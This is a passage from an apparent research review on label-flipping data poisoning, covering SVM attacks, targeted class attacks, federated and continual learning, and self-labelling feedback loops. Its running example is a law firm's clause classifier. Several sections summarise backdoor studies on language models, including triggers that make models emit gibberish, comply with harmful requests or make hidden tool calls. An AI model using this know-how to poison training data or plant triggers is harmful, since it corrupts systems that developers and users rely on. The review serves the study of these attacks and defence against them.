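Cross-entropy has a similar effect in a linear model. Flipping a clause's tag changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the indemnity score by exactly 1, whatever the model currently predicts. The gradient for each weight changes by that amount multiplied by the clause's value for the feature, so flipping the tag of a clause with extreme values shifts the weights most.

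A more flexible model can fit its decision boundary around each group of similar clauses. If one of 20 similar clauses has the wrong label, the 19 correct labels outweigh it, but the label on a clause with no close neighbours determines the model's prediction for the whole region around it.

The theory of pair noise predicted, by contrast, that flipping the labels of doubtful clauses would do more harm, because it assumes an ideal learner that classifies each kind of clause separately. A linear model uses one boundary for all clauses, and a mislabelled clause right beside that boundary adds very little to its loss.

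### Two optimisations, one inside the other

An attacker who can afford C flips faces this problem:

choose at most C flips to maximise error(trained model), where the trained model minimises the loss on the flipped labels

Choosing which labels to flip is an outer optimisation with the firm's ordinary training nested inside it, so the attacker has to train a model on each set of flips to evaluate it exactly. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, counted more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. They tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Ranking the examples once and flipping the top 20 is unreliable, because each flip changes the model and therefore the value of the next flip.

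Researchers therefore look for harmful sets of label flips rather than the most harmful one. Xiao and colleagues merged the two optimisations into one easier problem. Work on certified defences, such as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), calculates how many labels can be flipped without changing a prediction.

In one special case, an attacker can choose which labels to flip without training a model for each possible set of flips. The case involves preference labels, which record which of two replies a person preferred and are often used to train chat models. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, for the kind of model it analyses, flipping a preference label changes the gradient by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the weights. Training ends at the only point where the total gradient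 is zero, so an attacker who wants a particular final model can look for flips that make the gradient zero at that model's weights. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the fewest flips that would produce a target behaviour. Neither result applies directly to a deep network with all its weights in training, because the effect of a flip then changes as the weights do.

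### Random and chosen flips compared

Early work usually tested support vector machines (SVMs). In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) reported what they called a preliminary investigation. They gave a rule of thumb for choosing which labels to flip and a correction meant to make the SVM more robust.

Xiao and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing flips on ten public datasets. In the main experiments they trained on 200 examples, half from each class, tested on 800 others, and averaged over 60 repetitions. They measured how many labels had to be flipped before the error reached 50%, the error rate of random guessing on a balanced test. The table gives the mean over the ten datasets for a linear SVM and for one with an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries.

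| Labels flipped | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by optimisation | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Flipping labels near the boundary did the least harm, as in the example with eight clauses. For the linear SVM, optimisation was hardly better than flipping the furthest examples, but for the curved SVM it reduced the number of flips needed by about a third. Xiao and colleagues suggest that examples lie further apart in the space where the curved SVM works, so each label has more influence.

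The averages combine datasets with very different results. On dna, optimised flips were no better than random ones against the linear SVM. On covtype, two or three random flips among 100 examples brought the curved SVM to 50%, so that classifier was probably close to guessing before the attack. Some of the low figures in the right-hand column may be due as much to weak classifiers as to strong attacks.

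Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels in artificial data with two simple patterns. Optimised flips raised the curved SVM's error from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other, while random flips hardly changed it. Xiao's team also tested the corrected SVM that Biggio and colleagues had proposed. It withstood random flips, but optimised flips still degraded it badly.

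Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, attacked a linear classifier trained on 100 examples by flipping 20% of the labels, chosen to do harm. Over ten random splits of each dataset, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. They did not test random flips for comparison. A large factor can also come from a small starting error; if the error rose sixfold from 1%, for example, the classifier would still be 94% accurate.

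Li and Sen's review experiment provides more limited evidence of the same difference in a language model, with the selection of flips accounting for nearly half of GPT-2's loss. For deep networks more generally, Zhao and colleagues describe a method that approximately solves the nested problem and produces flips that also harm models the attacker cannot inspect.

### Failure on one class or subgroup

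Attackers have three main aims: to lower overall accuracy, to make the model fail on one class or subgroup, or to plant a hidden trigger that causes errors on demand. All the SVM attacks above are of the first kind, which is also the easiest to notice. Khan and Abusaqer, for example, describe the damage from their label flips as visible in standard measures.

An attacker who wants a model to miss one class can mislabel examples of that class alone. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested this on about 9,600 recordings of road traffic, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% trucks. He relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings used in training. The model then classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three seeds, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

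This effect may be smaller than it appears. In theory, mislabelling 26% of a class should cause errors only on recordings that are less than about 68% likely to be trucks. The small number of truck recordings could explain some of the additional errors. But if the clean model had recognised most trucks, missing 96% of them should also have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme measured no loss, so the clean model may already have missed many trucks. Another of his conditions has 192 flipped truck labels, which is more than the number of truck recordings in the training set. The experiment illustrates how a model can fail on a rare class without anyone noticing, but it is weak evidence that 48 flipped labels are enough to cause this.

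Attackers can target a subgroup smaller than a class. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes attackers who select examples by topic or by a keyword, such as a person's name. They can then change the labels without altering the text, expecting the model to make errors on the same kind of text later.

Suppose 30 of the firm's 500 indemnities protect one client, an insurer, and someone tags all 30 as assignments. If the model learns the insurer's name as a sign of an assignment, it will miss every new indemnity for that client. Recall across all indemnities might fall only from 100% to 94%, so the firm could overlook the problem even if it checked each class. It would have to measure recall for that client separately.

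### Hidden triggers

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor attack's success, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses accuracy on clean test data to measure its label-flipping attack. For its backdoor attack, it measures the share of malicious inputs containing the trigger that the model classifies as benign.

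Many backdoor attacks combine a trigger with a wrong label. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, measured how much the wrong label contributes. They trained BERT on 60,614 film review sentences, some of which contained a rare string of letters as the trigger. When the triggered sentences were negative but labelled "positive", fewer than 300, or about 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify every triggered negative sentence as positive. When they were positive and correctly labelled, it took almost 3,000 to get the same result. Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at about 95% in both cases. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) used similar rates on the same dataset, 0.5% to 1% with wrong labels and 5% to 7% with correct ones, but did not test whether lower rates would work.

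The difference in gradient size probably explains this. If the model already gives a positive sentence a 95% probability of being positive, the correct label produces a gradient of only 0.05 on the trigger's weight. A negative sentence that the model gives a 5% probability of being positive, but that is labelled "positive", produces a gradient of 0.95. Consistent with this, Gupta and Krishna needed only about a fifth as many correctly labelled positive sentences after rewording them so that a model misclassified them as negative.

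An attacker can also install a trigger by changing only the labels. Zhao and colleagues list one such attack, FLIP, by Jha and colleagues, which chooses wrong labels for unaltered images so that training has nearly the same effect as training on images with the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined 1,500 of these wrong labels, meant to make a model classify trucks as deer. Of these, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 were "deer", so a defender who checks only for trucks labelled as deer would miss some.

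### Does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

More clean data seems to do little to dilute the damage from hidden triggers, although most experiments report a flip rate, which is based on the assumption that it does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

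With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, and with 100 none did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

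The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-weight model to make a hidden call to an outside tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data still mattered because the model needed enough clean examples to learn to behave normally when the trigger was absent. The paper varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it tests dilution over a narrower range than Souly and colleagues did.

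These results do not show that a fixed number of wrong labels can lower a model's accuracy in general. A trigger is a phrase that clean documents almost never contain, so hardly any clean examples counteract the wrong labels. Ordinary indemnity wording, however, appears in every correctly tagged indemnity. If 250 indemnities are mistagged, they make up half of a class of 500 but only 5% of a class of 5,000, where the correct tags easily outweigh them.

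In a theoretical analysis, *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) also finds that the trigger's reliability and the loss of ordinary accuracy depend on different quantities. It assumes that each poisoned example adds a separate small push towards the attacker's answer. The chance that the trigger fails then shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, k. The loss of ordinary accuracy grows only in proportion to k/N, their share of the N training examples. With k fixed at 250, increasing N from 10,000 to a million would cut that loss by a factor of 100.

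In the language-model experiments, poisoning left ordinary behaviour intact. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well on standard tests as models trained without poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise reports that poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on ordinary prompts at every later stage of training.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the attack with 100, 200 and 300 training examples, so their results allow a direct test for broad damage. The table gives the average number of optimised label flips that brought the error to 50%.

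| Training examples | Flips needed, linear SVM | Flips needed, SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 8 |
| 200 | 55 | 22 |
| 300 | 78 | 38 |

The number of flips grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set for the linear SVM, and faster than that for the nonlinear one. These training sets are tiny, but the growth is very different from a near-constant number.

Attacks on a subgroup probably fall between the two cases. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. The wrong labels are best compared with the correct examples that share their features. Another 60 correctly tagged indemnities for one insurer would probably correct 30 mistagged ones, but adding 100,000 leases to the firm's archive would do nothing to correct them.

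### What the attacker has to know

The optimised attacks assume a very well-informed attacker. In the work of Paudice and colleagues, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss, and has a separate set of examples for measuring the damage. They call these assumptions unrealistic in practice but defend them as a way to study the worst case. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers take the victim's training procedure as known. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, found that none of the 11 attacks compared worked only without such knowledge. Attackers who cannot see the model usually develop the attack on a substitute, and the attack may do less damage to the real model.

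The attacker also needs control over the labels. Qiu says this assumption may be too strong, and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) classes label flipping as an attack that needs inside access for this reason. An annotator, a supplier of labels or a participant in shared training whose data nobody else sees can retag the firm's archive, but an outsider who can only publish text on the web cannot. Souly and colleagues also raise the possibility of attackers infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they say that researchers have studied its feasibility less.

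Someone with that access may need little technical knowledge. Against the linear SVM, flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary worked about as well as choosing flips by optimisation. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a model of a malicious annotator who mislabels the easy cases. However, these are also the easiest errors to spot. A reviewer would question a textbook indemnity clause tagged "assignment" sooner than a borderline one, and Paudice and colleagues' defence relies on such examples having neighbours with a different label.

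The number of labels an attacker can change is a tighter limit on broad damage. An annotator who tags a tenth of the clauses can mislabel at most 10% of them, which was too few to reduce any of the linear SVMs to guessing. The limit is much weaker when the target is a single class. If the firm sends every indemnity clause to one specialist, that person controls all the labels in the class and can make the model miss it without knowing anything about how the model works.

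## Retraining with new wrong labels in each round

An annotator or a faulty import script that mislabels a tenth of one batch of clauses can do the same to the next. How the damage builds up depends on which clauses the firm trains on in each round, and on whether it trains a new model or continues training the old one.

### What arithmetic can settle

Suppose the firm begins with 10,000 correctly tagged clauses and adds 1,000 in every round, 200 of them with wrong tags. If it retrains from scratch on everything it has collected, the flip rate after n rounds is

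flip rate = 200n / (10,000 + 1,000n)

If it updates the old model on the newest 1,000 clauses alone, the flip rate is 20% from the first round.

| Round | Flip rate in the whole collection | Flip rate in the newest batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 13.3% | 20% |
| 20, if all new tags are correct from round 11 | 6.7% | 0% |

The rate of wrong tags in the whole collection rises more and more slowly towards 20% but never reaches it, because the old correct tags remain. The wrong tags also remain, which slows the recovery once the new tags are correct. After ten bad rounds, the firm would need 180 rounds of correct tags to bring the rate down to 1%, unless someone corrected the archive.

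A model can improve even as the flip rate rises, because the collection is growing too. If there are two classes and the flips are random, 20,000 clauses at a flip rate of 10% are equivalent to about 12,800 clean ones under the earlier sample-size formula, which is more than the 10,000 the firm started with. By the same formula, the newest batch alone is equivalent to only 360 clean clauses.

Pair noise in a rare class is more dangerous. Suppose 500 of the original clauses are indemnities, each round adds 50 more, and a script tags all the new ones as assignments. After ten rounds, half of the indemnities in the collection have the wrong tag, though the overall flip rate is only 2.5%. One more round puts the wrong tags in the majority. If the script mistags only 60% of new indemnities, the wrong tags take 50 rounds to equal the correct ones, and at 50% or less they never do. But within the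 newest batch, a 60% rate gives the wrong tags a majority immediately.

These figures describe the data and don't determine how far one update moves the old model. They also assume that the error rate in new tags doesn't depend on the model, which is false when the model itself supplies the tags. As a rough illustration, suppose that each update on the newest batch replaces half of what the model had learned before. The effective flip rate would then be 10% after one bad round, 15% after two and nearly 20% after five. Five subsequent rounds of correct tags would bring it below 1%. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks recover like this, and whether they also lose what they learned from older clauses.

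### One relabelled class in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the participants. Each trains the model on its own examples and returns the new weights, which the server averages. Several law firms could build a clause classifier this way without showing one another their contracts. But the labels never reach the server, so nobody can check them centrally.

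Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied federated learning in which some participants mislabel their data. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10, and in separate runs those of Fashion-MNIST, at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants, and each trained for one epoch on its own share. The malicious participants relabelled every image of one class (the source) as another (the target) and otherwise followed the normal procedure, so they needed no knowledge of the model. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, choosing the malicious participants at random each time.

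The table gives the average loss of recall on the source class, in percentage points.

| Malicious participants | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses | Shirts relabelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

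With 40% of participants malicious, recall on dogs fell to zero, while overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. It fell by only 3.9, so recall must have risen elsewhere, most likely on cats. In the runs with 10% malicious participants, recall on cats rose by 3 points while recall on dogs fell by 6. In all six relabellings that Tolpegin and colleagues tried at that level, recall hardly changed for the eight classes not involved.

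Because each participant holds a random share of the images, 40% malicious participants means that 40% of dogs are labelled "cat". An ideal learner with all the data in one place would still recognise any dog that it was at least 84% sure of, but the federated model recognised none. The gap may arise because federated training averages weights instead of pooling labels. A malicious participant trains for a whole epoch on data with no correctly labelled dogs, so no correct label limits how far its weights move. An honest participant whose model already recognises dogs has small gradients and changes its weights little, so the average moves towards the malicious participants' weights.

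Relabelling airplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in most of the comparisons on CIFAR-10, even though a clean model confused dogs with cats 200 times in the test and airplanes with birds only 16 times. There is therefore no firm basis for assuming that indemnity clauses are safe from a script that labels them as a very different clause type.

### Early and late poisoning

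Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the poisoning took place, with 10% of participants malicious. When the malicious participants took part only before round 75, recall on the source class dropped during those rounds and then recovered quickly. The final models had roughly the same recall as models trained without poisoning. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds.

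When malicious participants joined only from round 75 onwards, recall swung up and down, and the final model depended heavily on who took part in the last round.

| Relabelling | Final recall with a malicious participant in the last round | Final recall with none in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
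| Trouser as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

The average gap was 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. Late poisoning lasts no longer than early poisoning, but it ends up in the finished model because few honest rounds follow it. Recall returned to normal as soon as the server happened to pick fewer malicious participants, sometimes rising by 40 points or more from one round to the next.

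With five malicious participants among 50, and five places per round filled at random, about 58% of rounds include no malicious participants. An attacker can get selected more often by being available when others are not, for example by keeping devices plugged in and online during the day. When the researchers gave each place to a malicious participant with a probability of 60% to 90%, average recall over the later rounds could fall by more than 20 points.

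A later study supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained eight kinds of model on handwritten digits for ten rounds. A quarter of the participants were adversaries who shifted labels to the next digit. They attacked in every round, in three middle rounds or in the last three. The table shows the final accuracy of five of the models.

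| Model | No attack | Middle rounds | Last rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8% | 85.3% | 74.5% | 61.9% |
| Linear support vector classifier | 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 93.9% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 97.2% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Random forest | 77.7% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% |

After an attack in the middle rounds, most models recovered almost completely within three or four clean rounds. Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that early attacks have little effect, though they did not test an attack confined to the first rounds.

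The support vector classifier matched its unattacked result on every measure. Its training problem has a single best solution, so a participant who trains it fully should reach the same weights from any starting point. The random forest recovered least. The server keeps all earlier trees and adds new ones each round, so trees from clean rounds can outvote the poisoned ones but don't replace them.

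For the convolutional network and four other models, an attack in the last three rounds did more harm than an attack in all ten. This is hard to explain because the longer attack includes the same last three rounds. The models might have adjusted to constant poisoning, but the paper gives one figure per condition and no spread between repeated runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

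Clean rounds can correct the model's errors on a type of example only if they include correctly labelled examples of that type. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an "edge-case attack", in which the attacker mislabels unusual examples from the tail of the data. The attack worked best when the attacker held most of the examples of that kind, and updates from honest participants erased its effect when they held more of them. In the earlier insurer example, the model's recovery would therefore depend on whether another firm holds correctly tagged indemnities for the same client.

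### Wrong labels for an earlier task

A model updated only on new data can also lose old skills without any wrong labels, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights to suit the new examples, and nothing in the new data preserves what the model learned from the old ones. Continual learning means trying to train a model on a sequence of tasks without this loss. Some methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another, generative replay, trains a second model to imitate the old examples and mixes these imitations into the new data.

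Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, tested whether wrong labels could make a continual learner forget one chosen task. The learner trained on five tasks in order. They left the data for the first three tasks clean, then added mislabelled examples of task 1 to the data for tasks 4 and 5. In Rotation MNIST, the learner identifies digits in images rotated by a different angle for each task. In the Split datasets, it distinguishes between two classes in each task, such as 0 and 1. With generative replay, the final accuracy on task 1 was as follows.

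| Dataset | No poisoning | 1% of examples poisoned | 3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST | 93.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |
| Split MNIST | 87.1% | 22.9% | 8.9% |
| Split SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 71.0% | 35.5% | 20.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% |

On Split MNIST with 3% poisoning, the score was below the 10% expected from guessing among all ten digits, so the model had learned wrong answers as well as losing the right ones. Accuracy on most other tasks changed little, but there were exceptions. On Rotation MNIST, for example, 1% poisoning reduced accuracy on task 2 from 95.8% to 89.6%. A developer who tested only the newest task would not have noticed the damage.

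A flip rate of 1% did so much damage partly because every real image of task 1 in the new data had a wrong label, so the flip rate within that task was 100%. The same could happen to the firm if it updates its model on a batch of 1,000 lease clauses that includes ten mistagged indemnities and no correctly tagged ones.

Replay should have counteracted the wrong labels, since by the fifth task the imitations of earlier tasks receive four fifths of the weight in training. Liu and Ditzler did not determine why it failed. The network may have told real images from imitations and applied the wrong labels only to the real ones, and the test images are also real. It's less clear why accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 held up so well. Its images vary more than digits do, so a few mislabelled ones may have less influence on how the network classifies the rest.

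Penalising changes to important weights offered limited protection. On Rotation MNIST, one such method, elastic weight consolidation, scored 63.2% on task 1 with clean data, 60.8% with 1% poisoning and 41.1% with 3%. Its score fell less than replay's with 1% poisoning, but its clean score was 30 points lower than replay's.

### Whether clean rounds undo the damage

The federated models recovered from up to 75 rounds of poisoning, but in other experiments, early wrong labels caused damage that later clean training never removed.

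Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made copies of CIFAR-10 images with some pixels blanked out, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorized them. They then trained it further on the original images with true labels. The table shows the final test accuracy of one network, ResNet18, after this procedure and after training from a fresh start on true labels. The rows differ in which common training aids they used in the clean phase. Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the images, and momentum means each step carries over part of the previous ones.

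| Training on true labels | Fresh start | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No aids | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Without augmentation or a weight penalty, the network fitted every true label in the clean phase but still lost 29 points on new images. Its weights moved only about a fifth as far as they did when training from a fresh start. The network already had a complicated set of rules for telling individual images apart, and could fit the true labels by adjusting these rules slightly. Once it had fitted them all, the loss was close to zero, so training barely changed the weights after that. With augmentation and the weight penalty, the old solution no longer had a low loss, so training moved the weights far from it and the damage almost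 disappeared.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a network that reached only 48% test accuracy after memorizing random labels and then learning the true ones. Training it with fresh random label noise brought its accuracy to within 1% of a normally trained network's. The changing noise kept the gradient from vanishing, so the weights kept moving until they reached a solution that worked better on new images. A fixed set of wrong labels does not have this effect, because the network can memorize it.

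Momentum and a weight penalty do not always repair the damage from wrong labels. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) started training on CIFAR-10 with every label wrong and corrected the same number after each epoch, until all were right after epoch 1,000. They then trained for another 1,500 epochs on the clean data. Training accuracy recovered almost fully, but test accuracy settled at a clearly lower level. They used both momentum and a weight penalty, which together had made the starting point irrelevant in the previous experiment. However, they also kept the step size constant and left out batch normalisation, which is commonly used to rescale a network's internal signals. Either of these choices, or the long period of bad labels, might explain the different result.

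Part of the lasting harm may come from changes in the data rather than from wrong labels. When Igl and colleagues used only correct labels but began with a small part of the dataset and gradually added to it, test accuracy still suffered. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) compared networks trained on half the data and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from the start. The two-stage networks scored between zero and about 7 points lower on new examples, depending on the model and dataset. The gap was larger when the first stage had a smaller share of the data, so a firm that adds 1,000 clauses to 10,000 should lose less in any one round. But its updated model could do worse than expected even if the new labels are correct.

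### Why the results conflict

The sharpest disagreement is between two federated experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) gave participants only part of their data, for example 30%, in the early rounds and restored the rest later. Unless they restored it by about round 20, final accuracy was lower no matter how many rounds followed. Tolpegin and colleagues did not stop their early poisoning until round 75, yet found no lasting loss.

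Yan and colleagues withheld data but left the labels correct, which resembles the two-stage training in the warm-start experiments. In the poisoned runs, some labels were wrong, but honest participants supplied correctly labelled images of every class throughout. One participant in ten relabelled one class in ten, so only about 1% of all labels were wrong, whereas all of them were wrong at the start of Igl and colleagues' runs. The network could learn normal visual features from the other 99%, and later rounds had to correct only how it used those features for one class.

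An earlier experiment on a single network supports this explanation. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 data with various defects for the first epochs, then on normal data for 160 more. Blurred images permanently reduced accuracy if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, and in the worst case tripled the final error. When the researchers permuted the labels instead, the network quickly returned to normal accuracy once the correct labels were restored.

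Permuting labels only renames the classes. If every dog is called a cat and every cat a ship, the network still has to learn what dogs look like, and afterwards only its last layer needs to change. Blur removes fine detail, so the lower layers never learn to use it. Achille and colleagues measured how strongly each layer affected the output. After a long period of blur, the top layer dominated, and it stayed dominant even when the images were sharp again. The effect grew with the number of layers. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same dependence on depth in a much simpler model that can be analysed mathematically, so the dependence is unlikely to be specific to one image network.

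Consistently tagging indemnity clauses as "assignment" is closer to renaming than to random labelling, because the tag still depends on the clause's content. Later correct tags should therefore undo much of the effect, provided they include enough indemnities. Random tags on a large share of clauses are riskier if the model trains long enough to memorize them. The federated evidence can't rule out a small permanent loss even in the favourable case, because Tolpegin and colleagues judged recovery by the recall of a single class, which varies from round to round.

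It is uncertain how far these results apply to contracts, because the experiments used image classifiers, mostly trained from scratch. A clause classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model, and early wrong labels may do less harm to features the model has already learned. A firm that has corrected its archive can avoid the problem by discarding the old weights and fine-tuning the original pretrained model again. The old tags can then affect the new model only if some remain in the data.

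## Retraining on labels the model made itself

Once the firm's classifier works well, lawyers will probably stop checking most of the tags it gives to clauses in new contracts. They will correct a few, and the rest will enter the archive unchecked. At the next retraining round, the model learns partly from its own earlier answers, which researchers call a feedback loop. Because of this loop, the model can go on producing wrong tags even after someone repairs a faulty import script that was also producing them.

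Suppose the archive holds 500 indemnity clauses with similar wording, and the script tagged 300 of them as assignments. The firm fixes the script but keeps the old tags. A model that follows the majority now tags every such clause as an assignment. Each round brings 100 new indemnity clauses, and lawyers tag some of them correctly while the model tags the rest.

| New indemnities tagged by lawyers | Wrong tags after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
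|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| 70 of 100 | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| 50 of 100 | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| 20 of 100 | 70% | 73% | 76% |

If lawyers supply 70 tags per round, the correct tags become the majority after three rounds, and the model then tags indemnities correctly too. If they supply 50 or fewer, the wrong tags remain the majority permanently, even though the script makes no new mistakes. A real archive has more varied wording, so the change would be less abrupt.

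Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested whether a language model would recover from a biased start if its own answers selected its labels. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. They then replaced each correct answer to questions about percentages, ratios and fractions with one 25% too large. After 200 steps, accuracy on such questions had fallen from 67% to 31%. From then on, they had the model answer the training questions again every 500 steps. They then gave about a fifth of the questions whichever label, correct or inflated, was closer to the model's answer, unless that answer was far from both.

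By step 1,700, accuracy had fallen to 13%, while the training loss had dropped from 0.246 to 0.022. A developer who watched only the loss would have thought training was going well. In a separate run with fixed wrong answers, accuracy fell to 11% after 1,000 steps, so the feedback did not speed up the damage. It also did not reverse it, even though the correct answer was available at every update.

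### A limit on how far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far such a loop can drift. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. All of them join the collection, and developers train a new model on the whole of it. The analysis follows one statistic, such as the share of clauses tagged "indemnity". The calibration error δ is the most by which this statistic can differ between a model's training data and its output. The difference between any later model's output and the original human labels then has a limit:

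bias amplification ≤ ((m + k) / m) · δ

If the model labels half of the new examples, m equals k and the factor is 2. If it labels 80%, k is four times m and the factor is 5. Suppose people tag 5% of clauses as indemnities, and the share each model tags is at most half a percentage point below the share in its training data. The model's share then cannot fall below 4% when it labels half of the new examples, or below 2.5% when it labels 80%. At 95% model labels the factor is 20, and the limit no longer rules out a share of zero.

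At a factor of 5, fresh human labels balance the model's bias. Suppose the collection has drifted by 4δ from the original labels. The next model adds δ, so its labels are off by 5δ. They make up 80% of the new batch, and the other 20% have no drift, so the average is 4δ and the collection drifts no further. Without fresh human labels, m is zero and the formula sets no limit on the drift.

The proof assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start, that the mix of incoming examples stays the same, and that δ does not grow as the collection grows. Drift here means departure from the human labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If the firm's annotators tag 30% of indemnities as assignments, a loop with a calibration error of zero preserves that 30% indefinitely.

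### Why a two-to-one ambiguity can become unanimous

The size of δ depends partly on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, with nothing in the picture to settle it. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likeliest label labels all the women "nurse", which overstates the proportion of nurses by 33 percentage points in one round. A model that samples, drawing each label at random according to its probabilities, still labels about two thirds of them "nurse".

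Sampling makes individual labels less accurate. On these photographs, the most likely label is right 67% of the time and a sampled one 56%. A firm could avoid this loss of accuracy in daily use by filing each clause under its most likely tag and using a sampled tag only for training.

Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always pick the most likely label. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks which fit every training label tend to predict each label about as often as it appeared in training, among examples they cannot tell apart. The digit network trained for 200 epochs did something similar when its accuracy fell to about the share of correct labels in its training set.

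### One stable experiment and two mixed ones

Taori and Hashimoto tested this loop on three tasks, adding 5,000 examples per round. For image classification, they used computer-generated pictures in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, half of them dogs, and started with 50,000. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model called dogs rose by only 0.3 points with 50% model labels and 0.8 points with 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the training set grew tenfold. The loop was stable, and retraining was worthwhile despite the slight bias.

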